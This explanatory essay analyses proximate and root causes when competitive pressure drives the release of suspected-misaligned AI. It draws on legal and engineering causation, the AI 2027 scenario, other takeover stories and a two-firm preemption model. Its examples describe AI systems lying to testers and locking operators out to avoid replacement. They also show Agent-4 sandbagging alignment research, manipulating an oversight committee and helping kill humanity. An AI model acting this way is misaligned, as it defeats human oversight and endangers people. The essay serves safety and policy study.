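# Proximate and root causes when competition drives deployment of misaligned AI

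## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Developers test for this before they release a system, but test results are often ambiguous, and a company that delays release to resolve the ambiguity may see a rival release first. If the company goes ahead and the system then does great harm, people will disagree about the cause. They may name the misalignment, the competition, or the people who decided to release the system. The cause they name affects what they will want done.

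In an invented case, a company finishes training a new model (a trained AI system), and its safety team finds that in some tests the model gives the testers false accounts of what it has done. This suggests deception but doesn't prove it, because the model may have misread the tests. The team asks for three months to investigate. A rival is about five weeks behind with a similar model, and several large customers will sign with whichever company releases first. The executives read the team's report and release the model on schedule. One customer, a power company, puts the model in charge of balancing an electric grid. In January, the power company's operators try to replace the model with a newer version, and it locks them out of the control system. Much of the grid fails in freezing weather, and several thousand people die.

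When the executives made their decision, the model was a suspect system, meaning that its developer had evidence, but not proof, that it was misaligned. Deployment means putting such a system to real use, whether a company sells it to the public, an army uses it in war, or the developer runs it only on its own computers.

### Three answers

One answer is that the model's misalignment killed these people. Nobody told it to lock its operators out. If it had accepted replacement, the same executives could have released it on the same day, under the same pressure, and the grid would have stayed up. On this view, the remedy is mostly technical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defense. Developers try to train an aligned model, with better oversight during training. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict its access so that a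 misaligned one can do less damage.

Another answer is structural pressure, meaning incentives that push any actor in the same situation towards the same choice. On this view it hardly matters who the executives were, because more cautious people with a rival five weeks behind and customers waiting would probably release too, or lose the market to somebody who did. The remedy is to change the situation through a rule that makes both companies wait, liability heavy enough to make haste unprofitable or, where the rivals are countries, an agreement between them.

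One could also blame the executives, who had the report and could have granted the three months. Competition put pressure on them but didn't force them to release the model, and people in charge of dangerous things are expected to withstand some pressure. Anyone who holds this view will want damages, dismissals or prosecutions, and perhaps a safety team with the power to stop a release. They will also be wary of blaming the model or the race, since the executives' lawyers might use either explanation as a defense.

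### But-for, proximate and root cause

The simplest causal test in law is the but-for test, which counts a condition as a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The US Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for discrimination cases, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), directs jurors to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Its example is a collision between a driver who ran a red light and another who failed to signal a turn. The collision would not have happened if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause.

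The but-for test gives the same result for the grid failure. If the model had had the goals its developers intended, nobody would have died. The same is true if the rival had been two years behind, because the executives would have granted the three months and the team would have found the fault. Nobody would have died if the executives had refused to release the model, either, unless the rival's model had then taken its place and done the same thing (a complication called preemption). All three candidates pass the test, but so do many conditions that no one would single out, such as the cold and the power company's decision to hand over its grid. As the Ninth Circuit's instruction also makes clear, a but-for cause need not be the sole cause or even the main one. Someone who believes that the race caused the deaths *and the executives did not* cannot use the but-for test to support the second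 claim.

The three results are not equally secure, though. It is close to true by definition that an aligned model would have left the operators in control. The claim that the executives would have waited if the rival had been further behind is a guess about their thinking. They may also have been overconfident, short of money, or tired of the safety team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that many reasons bear on a decision, and that sometimes nobody can be sure the decision would have changed without one of them. This difficulty mainly affects the structural answer, which depends on the rival having changed what the executives did.

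"Proximate cause" means one thing in engineering and another in law, and in this case the two meanings apply to different causes. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), written to give the agency's investigators a common vocabulary, applies the term to something that came immediately before the harm and directly produced it, and whose removal would have prevented it. On the grid, the lockout is the proximate cause in this sense.

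In law, a proximate cause is one connected closely enough with the harm to carry liability. The law needs this limit because but-for causes can be traced back without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The patient has a child, who later commits a murder. But for the doctor's mistake, the victim would be alive, yet the law does not hold the doctor responsible for the killing. Theorists disagree about how much the required closeness depends on causation and how much on policy about who should bear a risk.

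The closest cause in this sense may not be the most recent one. The lockout came last, but modern law places responsibility only on human beings and on bodies such as companies and states. So a court that wants to hold someone responsible for what happened to the grid has to look beyond the model to the developer, its executives or the power company.

A root cause is an earlier condition that produced the nearer causes and that an investigator treats as the place to stop tracing causes or to intervene. NASA gives the example of lights that go out because a fuse has blown. Someone can replace the fuse or repair the short in the wiring that blew it. But the root cause is the lack of money for maintenance, which led to the short, and until that changes, other circuits are likely to fail in the same way.

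The method is to keep asking why. Suppose the model locked its operators out because it had acquired, in training, a goal that its replacement would have thwarted. A model with that goal was running a grid because the executives released it despite the report. They released it because a rival was five weeks behind. Five weeks mattered so much because the customers would sign only once and no rule required either company to wait.

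The causal chain has no natural stopping point. NASA tells its investigators to continue until they have found the organizational factors, run out of data, or reached a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. The last condition is sensible for an agency with a budget and a launch schedule, but it makes the root cause depend on who is investigating. Under the same condition, the developer's investigators would stop at the company's release procedure, because they can rewrite it but cannot remove the competitor. A legislature could go one step further, to the missing rule. Each could call its finding the "root cause" without making a mistake.

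The philosopher R. G. Collingwood made much the same observation in 1940, in a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood*. A car stops on a steep hill. A physicist explains that the top of a hill is further from the centre of the earth than the bottom, so climbing takes more power. A man from the Automobile Association holds up a loose cable and says that the engine is running on three cylinders. Collingwood thought the hill would be the right cause to mention if the driver could flatten hills by stamping on them. The race to deploy AI is like the hill for a single company, which can't stop it, but it might be more like the cable for a government, or two governments acting together, if they could.

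Some safety engineers distrust the idea of a root cause. Lecture notes on system safety from 2016, on MIT OpenCourseWare, list "root cause seduction" as a common trap because believing in a single root cause gives "an illusion of control". According to the notes, people who look for one usually settle on an operator's error or a technical failure, fix that, and have the same accident again. This objection applies less to NASA's method than its name suggests, because NASA expects most accidents to have several root causes and wants investigators to fix the proximate causes too. NASA's *Using Root-Cause Analysis to Understand Failures* (2004) also warns that analysts tend to trace a failure only to the part or code that failed, so whatever produced the faulty part can produce others. An investigator who traced the grid failure to a flaw in the model's training and stopped there would have made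 this mistake.

### What someone may be asking for

People who ask for "the cause" of the grid failure may want an explanation of the deaths, a judgment about who is at fault, or a change that would prevent a repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nearly the same uses for the notion of cause. People use it to predict what will follow from given conditions, to identify the earlier conditions that best explain an event, and to decide how far an agent is responsible for the results of its actions.

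The answers can differ without conflicting. An engineer explaining why the grid went down will talk about the model, while a court will talk about the executives and what they had read. A regulator who fears the next such release, perhaps by the rival, may not care much about either, because punishing one company and repairing one model would leave another company with the same reasons to hurry. Collingwood held that explanations compete only when they answer the same question. Much of the dispute over AI and competition seems to be between people answering different questions, but some of it is real disagreement. Two people can both be asking about prevention and still disagree over whether better tests or a slower race would have saved more lives.

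Aviation rules separate two of these questions. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, the sole objective of a safety investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson similarly argues that accident models should go beyond blame so that engineers can also learn about social and organizational factors.

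The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré distinguished between explaining an event and attributing it to someone, but Dray, in an article on their book, found the distinction "remarkably elusive". One reason it is hard to draw is that blame has effects. If courts make the developer pay for the grid, the next company's executives will look harder at their own safety team's report, so a finding of fault helps with prevention. Blame also depends on explanation, because it is difficult to call the executives negligent without some view of what they could have done instead, and that depends on how much pressure the race put on them.

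### Where the dispute began

In the late 2010s, writers commonly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both labels tend to focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, and therefore on remedies at that step, such as restricting the malicious user or making the engineer more careful. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology shapes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology in turn. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

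Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was an Uber self-driving car that struck and killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the brittleness of the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed that more and better engineers might have helped, but they thought these pressures would have to change as well. They expected this to be hardest between countries, which have no common authority to write the rules.

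"Structural risk" soon became a third category alongside accidents and misuse, which was not quite the original proposal. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk. Accidents and misuse can both have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the danger from AI "is structural". One can instead ask how much the incentives contributed to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it. The separate categories are still in use, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as separate areas, and concentrates on the first two.

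Krueger (2023) made the argument about blame in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, published that January on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Krueger complained that calling an AI catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the system, when "they should have known better" and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger also objected to "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expected reckless deployment by somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and thought that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

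In the comments, the safety researcher Rohin Shah countered that "structural" is the word that sounds as though no particular person or organization was in the wrong. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, Shah wrote, and still blame Boeing for them. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, added that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger called Shah's point a good one, but said that without the structural description, people would conclude that developers need only be more careful and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less so.

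Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of words, as Byrnes suspected, and Krueger later explained that the main objection was to using the two words as a dichotomy. But Shah and Krueger also had different worries. Shah was concerned about fault, and how easily talk of structure excuses everyone, while Krueger was concerned about prevention. Both worries can be justified, and one can consistently hold, as Krueger did, that the danger is mostly structural and that the developers are reckless.

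A reader objected to Clarke that the Uber engineers must have realized they were making the car less safe, so the crash was not just an accident. Clarke agreed, and answered that when things go wrong the reason can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. To Clarke, trying to decide which one it "mostly" was seemed unclear and rather unnecessary.

Another comment below Clarke's post took a finer scale from law. It runs from intent, through knowing that harm will be a side effect, to recklessness (knowing there is a chance of harm), negligence (failing to know when one should have) and finally accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know. The executives in the grid case were reckless on this scale, because they had read in a report that there was a chance of harm. But the scale sorts people only by what they wanted and what they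 knew, so it doesn't account for the rival five weeks behind.

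## AI 2027 and other takeover stories: how the decision to deploy is portrayed

People who study the dangers of AI have written several stories in which AI systems take control of the world. In some of them, the people in charge are warned about their system but keep using it because a rival is close behind, as the executives did in the grid case. These stories are more detailed than most arguments about race pressure, because the writer has to decide who was warned, what they were told and why the warning didn't stop anyone.

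The best-known takeover story is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wrote it because they thought nobody had written a good scenario that followed events all the way through. The story runs month by month to a committee vote in October 2027, and then splits into two endings.

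### What OpenBrain knows about Agent-4

The leading company in AI 2027 is an American firm called OpenBrain. By September 2027, it relies on a model called Agent-4 for its AI research. About 300,000 copies of the model work at about 50 times the speed of human thought, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The public has never heard of Agent-4. OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using the model internally, which counts as deployment even though the company isn't selling it.

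AI 2027 states outright that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, that training couldn't distinguish honest statements from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ended up wanting to keep doing AI research and to gain influence, and it tolerates OpenBrain's rules as a chief executive might tolerate regulations. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

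Nobody at OpenBrain can see this directly, but some of their test results are odd. When they add "noise" to copies of Agent-4, a disturbance that ought to make a model worse, the copies get better at some alignment research tasks, though not at most other tasks. This suggests that the undisturbed model is putting effort into doing that research badly. Probes, tools that look for signs of particular thoughts in a model's internal activity, keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes when the model's work has nothing to do with either. The company has also experimented with "model organisms", models deliberately misaligned for study. The results indicate that a model hostile to the company could stay hostile through training without anyone noticing.

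The less worried staff reply that probes can give false alarms, and so can tests that try to provoke bad behavior. They say the model organisms show that OpenBrain could miss a hostile model, but not that Agent-4 is one. They also point out that an older model, Agent-3, checks every line of code, so perhaps Agent-4 could do little harm even if it were hostile. This last argument is the weakest, since Agent-4 is much more intelligent than its monitor and also runs the company's cybersecurity. Still, there is "no smoking gun", so the safety team has to base its memo on the results taken together.

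OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and use it to build a more transparent system, and the company's leaders are interested. But the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain now makes eight or nine years of ordinary progress in two months, so even this small lead could decide which country controls the future.

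### The vote and what follows

A whistleblower then gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders call for a pause. The White House, already nervous, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a slowdown would lose the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

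In one ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. OpenBrain edits the Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs go away. "The problem was real and the fixes didn't work," the narrator says. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which OpenBrain starts using internally in November 2027. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By the time the public gets access to it in 2028, people have probably lost their last chance to regain control. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, design a joint successor that both governments accept as part of a peace deal. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

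In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down, partly from fear of misalignment and partly under public pressure. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research less than a third as much, but it reasons in English that people can read. OpenBrain uses it to develop aligned models, and a small committee of humans stays in charge.

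The slowdown ending has a weak spot, because a model that already runs much of the company would have every reason to influence the committee's vote. The slowdown seems possible only if Agent-4 is far better at research than at politics, or if the committee acts before Agent-4 finds out.

### How far the rival explains the vote

The memo, the leak and the two-month gap are the same in both endings of AI 2027, and the result of the vote changes if two members change sides. So within the story, the vote and the misalignment are both but-for causes of the deaths. It is harder to say whether the rival, DeepCent, is one too, because there is no third ending in which it is two years behind.

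The race ending of AI 2027 gives some reason to doubt that fear of losing the lead explains OpenBrain's decision. By November, DeepCent has dropped to three months behind, and the Chinese leader, frightened by the argument that the AIs are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, who nods. OpenBrain's leaders now cite their lead as a reason to continue, although in October they had gone ahead because they might lose it.

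American officials had also helped create the pressure the committee felt. During the summer China approached US diplomats about an arms control treaty, but Washington preferred to extend its lead. New export controls on chips made the gap more likely to grow than shrink. The White House also had a plan to give OpenBrain its American competitors' datacenters, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent, against DeepCent's 10 percent. In the slowdown ending the government takes roughly this step, and OpenBrain regains its lead. The committee in the race ending could have tried the same thing.

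The fear of falling behind was still reasonable, and a committee member who had voted to continue could fairly say that a pause was a gamble. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has lost its whole lead by December 2027. China also wants a mutual slowdown that month, but the two governments reach no agreement because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the other to comply.

DeepCent is a better example of structural pressure. In the slowdown ending, its people know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model has the same fault. They have a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power and can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government gives in to wishful thinking and orders them to use an alignment method that is quick and reduces performance only slightly. It doesn't work, and the next model secretly betrays the government. So people in a different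 country and political system do roughly what the six committee members did in the race ending. One would expect this if an actor's position mattered more than its character, although the same people invented both groups.

OpenBrain takes a similar risk in April 2028, in the ending that turns out well. Its staff can't be sure that a new superintelligent model, Safer-4, is aligned, since AI systems wrote most of the tests. Some staff beg for more time, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. There are fewer warning signs than in October, but the argument for going ahead is the same. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, so the question of fault doesn't arise.

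### What the authors have revised

Kokotajlo and colleagues have changed their forecast dates several times. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all the coding work of the best engineers in March 2027 and all the work of the best AI researchers in August 2027. After publishing it, they began to expect slower progress. Kokotajlo's median estimate for a similar coding milestone was late 2029 until the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved it up to mid-2028.

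In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to roughly the original dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. Their main reason was a report in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for most of the difference. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up has come five months earlier than in the story.

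AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up story, changes the race by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. It also revises the assumption that a company will shut down its best model after learning that it is misaligned.

Neither ending of AI 2027 was a recommendation. Its authors first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way people could keep control from the same starting point. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they consider the technical assumptions in the second ending optimistic. In July 2026 they published their own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves about a decade for work on alignment.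 Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outside groups can check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

These remedies mainly target the race, but the reason for them is partly technical. Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If alignment were easy, they would have much less reason to worry about a race.

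### Other stories

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a story similar to the race ending of *AI 2027*. A company builds a powerful model called U3, which automates its research. People worry about U3's alignment and about thought processes they can't read, but commercial and geopolitical competition is so intense that the company largely ignores these concerns. U3 pretends to cooperate while it covertly gains control of the company's infrastructure. The warning is vaguer than the memo about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, and no single vote decides the outcome.

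The developers in Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, are more conscientious. They test their systems, have to reach some level of safety before they can sell anything, and respond to problems when they appear. But safety is hard to measure and the incentives to move quickly are strong, so they can remove a worrying behavior without removing its source. OpenBrain's quick fixes have the same effect, but some people at OpenBrain know that the source remains.

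Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) has two parts. In the first, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and these gradually drift away from what anyone wanted, such as reducing crime. Countries that try to stop doing this fall behind economically and militarily. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because looking helpful is a good way to gain it. A crisis later sets off a chain of failures that people can't reverse.

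In Andrew Critch's "production web" story, from 2021, companies adopt AI tools that help manage them, and the more a company automates, the faster it can make deals. Companies whose boards insist on human oversight fall behind their competitors. Eventually the automated companies do most of their business with one another, and they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air. It makes little difference who runs any one company, because competitors would replace a more cautious one.

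*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues published in 2023, illustrates its chapter on races with stories about armies and the economy. In the military case, each side gives AI more authority because people decide too slowly to keep up with the other side's machines. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that automated retaliation could turn an accident into a war.

| Story | What people knew | Pressure | Who decided | What the author treats as the cause |
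|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, OpenBrain in the race ending | Indirect signs that the model was sabotaging research | A rival two months behind | A committee, by six votes to four | Misalignment, let through by the race and wishful thinking |
| AI 2027, DeepCent in the slowdown ending | A similar American model had proved hostile | A rival with five times the computing power | The Chinese government | The same mixture, with fewer options |
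| Clymer | Worries about alignment and unreadable reasoning | Commercial and geopolitical competition | The company, by largely ignoring the worries | A deceptive model and a race that drowned out the worries |
| Cold Takes | Early problems, which developers believed they had fixed | Strong incentives to move fast | Many developers | Safety that is hard to measure, and haste |
| Christiano | A vague sense that something was wrong | Falling behind economically or militarily | Nobody in particular | Training on what is easy to measure, and influence-seeking systems |
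| Critch | Little about any one system that would have helped | Losing business to more automated companies | Nobody in particular | Competition itself |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The general risks of automation | An enemy or competitor that acts faster | Commanders and managers, step by step | The race |

In the last four rows, no one has to deploy a system they suspect is misaligned. On the legal scale from intent to accident, OpenBrain's committee was reckless, because it had heard the case against Agent-4. Karnofsky's developers might be negligent if they should have known that their tests were poor. Critch's managers may not be at fault, since each bought a tool that did what it was sold to do.

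The stories also differ over how much one decision can matter. In AI 2027, two votes save the world. In Critch's story, no single refusal would save it, because other companies would carry on. A stronger safety team might rescue OpenBrain, but in Critch's story such a team would have nothing to report to managers.

### Why anyone would use a system they suspect

The decision to continue is puzzling because the people who make it stand to die with everybody else. Joe Carlsmith addressed this puzzle in his 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He thought it possible, though less likely than not, that building a capable system that never seeks power in unintended ways would be much harder than building one that sometimes does but still looks attractive to use. A developer certain that a system would seize power would have little reason to deploy it, but one who thinks it probably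 won't has to weigh the risk against large benefits. Several things distort that judgment.

A developer that releases an AI system gets much of the benefit and bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but has a 2 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion, and the release looks profitable. Competition makes this worse, because if a rival will deploy a similar system anyway, a company that holds back gives up the $10 billion and may not make the world any safer.

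Carlsmith also pointed to the number of developers. If ten of them could deploy such a system and each had an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one would misjudge it is about 65 percent. A system that seeks power also has a reason to behave well in tests, because deployment gives it more opportunities to gain power. If this misleads the developers, their mistake is partly the system's doing, which makes it harder to separate misalignment from human judgment as causes.

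If a weaker system misbehaves in an obvious way, developers and governments may become more careful before a stronger one arrives. Carlsmith counted this as one of the ways the world might avoid a disaster.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is less confident. He argues in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* that a company might keep using a model despite strong evidence that it was trying to escape. This could sometimes be justified, for example if a responsible company judged that a model it knew to be scheming (secretly working against its developer) would help it reduce a greater danger from other companies' AI. But a company might also keep using the model without such a justification. OpenBrain's committee could say that its evidence was inconclusive, but Shlegeris doubts that even conclusive evidence would be enough to make a company stop.

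In AI 2027's happier ending, OpenBrain knowingly uses a misaligned model, Safer-1, because people can follow its reasoning closely enough to notice if it is plotting against them, and because studying it shows them how to train a better one. Knowingly deploying a misaligned system can therefore be justified, depending on the precautions and on what would happen otherwise.

Any company in a race can claim that its rivals are worse. Shlegeris therefore proposes a minimum standard: the company should disclose the evidence and halt virtually all use of models at least as capable as the one it caught. It should resume only if an independent group with no stake in the decision concludes that resuming is the best way to reduce risk. Shlegeris guesses that companies would be less responsible than this. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee wouldn't have met the standard, since company leaders sat on it.

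### What a story can show

A story can show how a warning might fail to stop anyone, even if the people involved aren't all malicious or foolish. It can also include details that a general argument leaves vague, such as a rival who keeps asking for a pause. But it isn't evidence that such things happen often. Karnofsky says the Cold Takes piece is more about visualizing possibilities than providing arguments, and the podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a reading of Clymer's story, call it "fictional yet plausible".

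The number of these stories is weak evidence of how companies would behave, because the writers set out to describe a catastrophe. Companies that read the memo, shelve the model and lose some customers may be common, but they wouldn't appear in a takeover story. The writers also read one another's work. AI 2027 cites an experiment by Redwood Research, where Clymer works and where Shlegeris published the argument about caught models. When several of them describe a safety team that loses the argument, they may be repeating a single idea.

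Adding details to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to come true. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for a separate argument for every step from the first failure to the final outcome, since evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. They also distinguish deployment under competition from misalignment, because the two can have different causes and need different safeguards.

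Carlsmith's report splits the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened: 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Their product is about 5 percent, although most of the steps look fairly likely on their own. The figures are Carlsmith's judgments, and Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 percent. But a reader who disagrees can at least see which figure to change, whereas AI 2027 has its committee vote six to four in order to explore both results.

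It is also hard to settle what caused a disaster from these stories because the narrator tells readers too much. Readers of the race ending know that Agent-4 is hostile, so the six members who voted to continue look worse than they might have at the time, when the probe readings could all have been false alarms. Real investigators have to work out what a model was trying to do, and they can't read a second ending in which the vote went the other way.

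Some of the people who would make such decisions now describe their own position similarly. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they couldn't safely slow on their own, and were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Their accounts are better evidence of pressure than a story is, though executives who expect blame have a reason to describe the pressure as irresistible.

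## A two-firm race: which condition is the cause?

Companies in a race often say that if they held back, a rival would go ahead instead. If that is true, a company's decision to release a dangerous system doesn't change whether the harm happens, and it is hard to say in what sense the decision caused the harm. A hypothetical race between two firms is simple enough to work through by hand.

Firms A and B have each trained an AI system. Both systems are misaligned, and either would cause the same catastrophe if its owner released it. A's safety team warns the manager in charge, who ignores the warning. The customers will all sign with the first firm to release, so B will release only if A doesn't. Four conditions describe the situation, and each is either 1 (true) or 0 (false):

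- S: the firms are under competitive pressure.
- N: A's manager ignores the warning.
- M_A: A's system is misaligned.
- M_B: B's system is misaligned.

Three rules determine what happens next:

- A releases its system if S and N are both 1.
- B releases its system if S is 1 and A has not released.
- A catastrophe follows if either firm releases a misaligned system.

In the story all four conditions equal 1, so A releases, B stays out, and A's system causes the catastrophe.

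### What the but-for test misses

To apply the but-for test, one changes a single condition and works out the rest from the rules.

| What changes | Does A release? | Does B release? | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| No competitive pressure (S = 0) | No | No | No |
| A's manager heeds the warning (N = 0) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A's system is aligned (M_A = 0) | Yes | No | No |
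| B's system is aligned (M_B = 0) | Yes | No | Yes |

The pressure and the misalignment of A's system are but-for causes, and the manager's decision is not. If the manager had listened, B would have released its own system and the same people would have died. If B had been the faster firm, its manager's decision would have failed the test in the same way. Neither firm's decision can therefore be a but-for cause of the catastrophe, even though one of the firms is bound to release a system that causes it.

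Philosophers call this problem preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a situation where either of two routes to an outcome might have been enough, but only one operates and it keeps the other from operating. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, give an example with the same structure as the race. Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands ready to do it if Assassin doesn't. Victim would have died anyway, but nobody concludes that Assassin didn't kill him.

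Some of the results in the table depend on how the rules describe the market. M_A passes the test only because B stays out once A has released, so a safe system from A would have kept B's dangerous one off the market. If the market had room for both firms, B would have released anyway, and the pressure would be the only one of the four conditions to pass. The pressure passes because the first rule has A release only when it is under pressure. An overconfident manager would release even without a rival. Similarly, OpenBrain's leaders in AI 2027 carried on when they thought they were winning. The test takes the rules as given, so it can't show that they are true of any real company.

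### Holding the rival still

Two computer scientists, Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of causation that handles preemption better, and they and others have revised it since. The simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Put in words, an event caused an outcome if three things are true:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
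- There are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if those facts had stayed as they actually were and the event had not happened, the outcome would not have happened either.
- The event contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing can't.

If no other facts need to stay fixed, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under Halpern's definition.

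In the standard illustration, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it a moment later. But Billy's rock does not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever Billy does.

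We hold fixed the fact that B did not release. If A's manager had heeded the warning, neither system would have reached anyone and there would have been no catastrophe. The manager's decision is therefore a cause, along with the pressure and the misalignment of A's system. The misalignment of B's system is not a cause, since A's release is enough for the catastrophe whatever B's system is like. These conclusions roughly match most people's intuitions.

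Earlier versions of the definition let an analyst give the other variables values they never had. Under those versions, even M_B is a cause of this catastrophe, because the analyst can suppose that A holds back and B releases its system. B never did, so Halpern's stricter rule seems better here.

The result also depends on which facts the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out whether B released and derives the catastrophe directly from the four conditions, there is no inaction to hold fixed, and the manager's decision is no longer a cause on its own. Under Halpern's definition, N and M_B together become a cause, because changing both would have prevented the catastrophe but changing either one alone would not. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that one thing may cause another in one causal model and not in a different one. A lawyer for A's manager could exploit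 this by leaving out whether B released, without saying anything false. One could answer that whether B released is an obvious question, and that a description without it omits the fact that distinguishes the two firms.

A more serious objection is that holding B's inaction fixed seems like cheating. We have to imagine that A waits, the pressure continues, and B passes up the whole market, although under the rules B would release. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that one can defend the method by appeal to similarity, the idea that a "what if" question should depart as little as possible from what actually happened. B did nothing in the actual case, so it does nothing in the imagined one. But this keeps B's behavior the same only by changing how B responds to its rival.

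Halpern discusses a case where the method gives a bad answer. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good. Victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote is a cause of Victim's survival, even though Assassin would not have added the poison without it. Halpern's remedy is to disregard imagined situations that are much less normal than what happened, such as one where Assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote in it.

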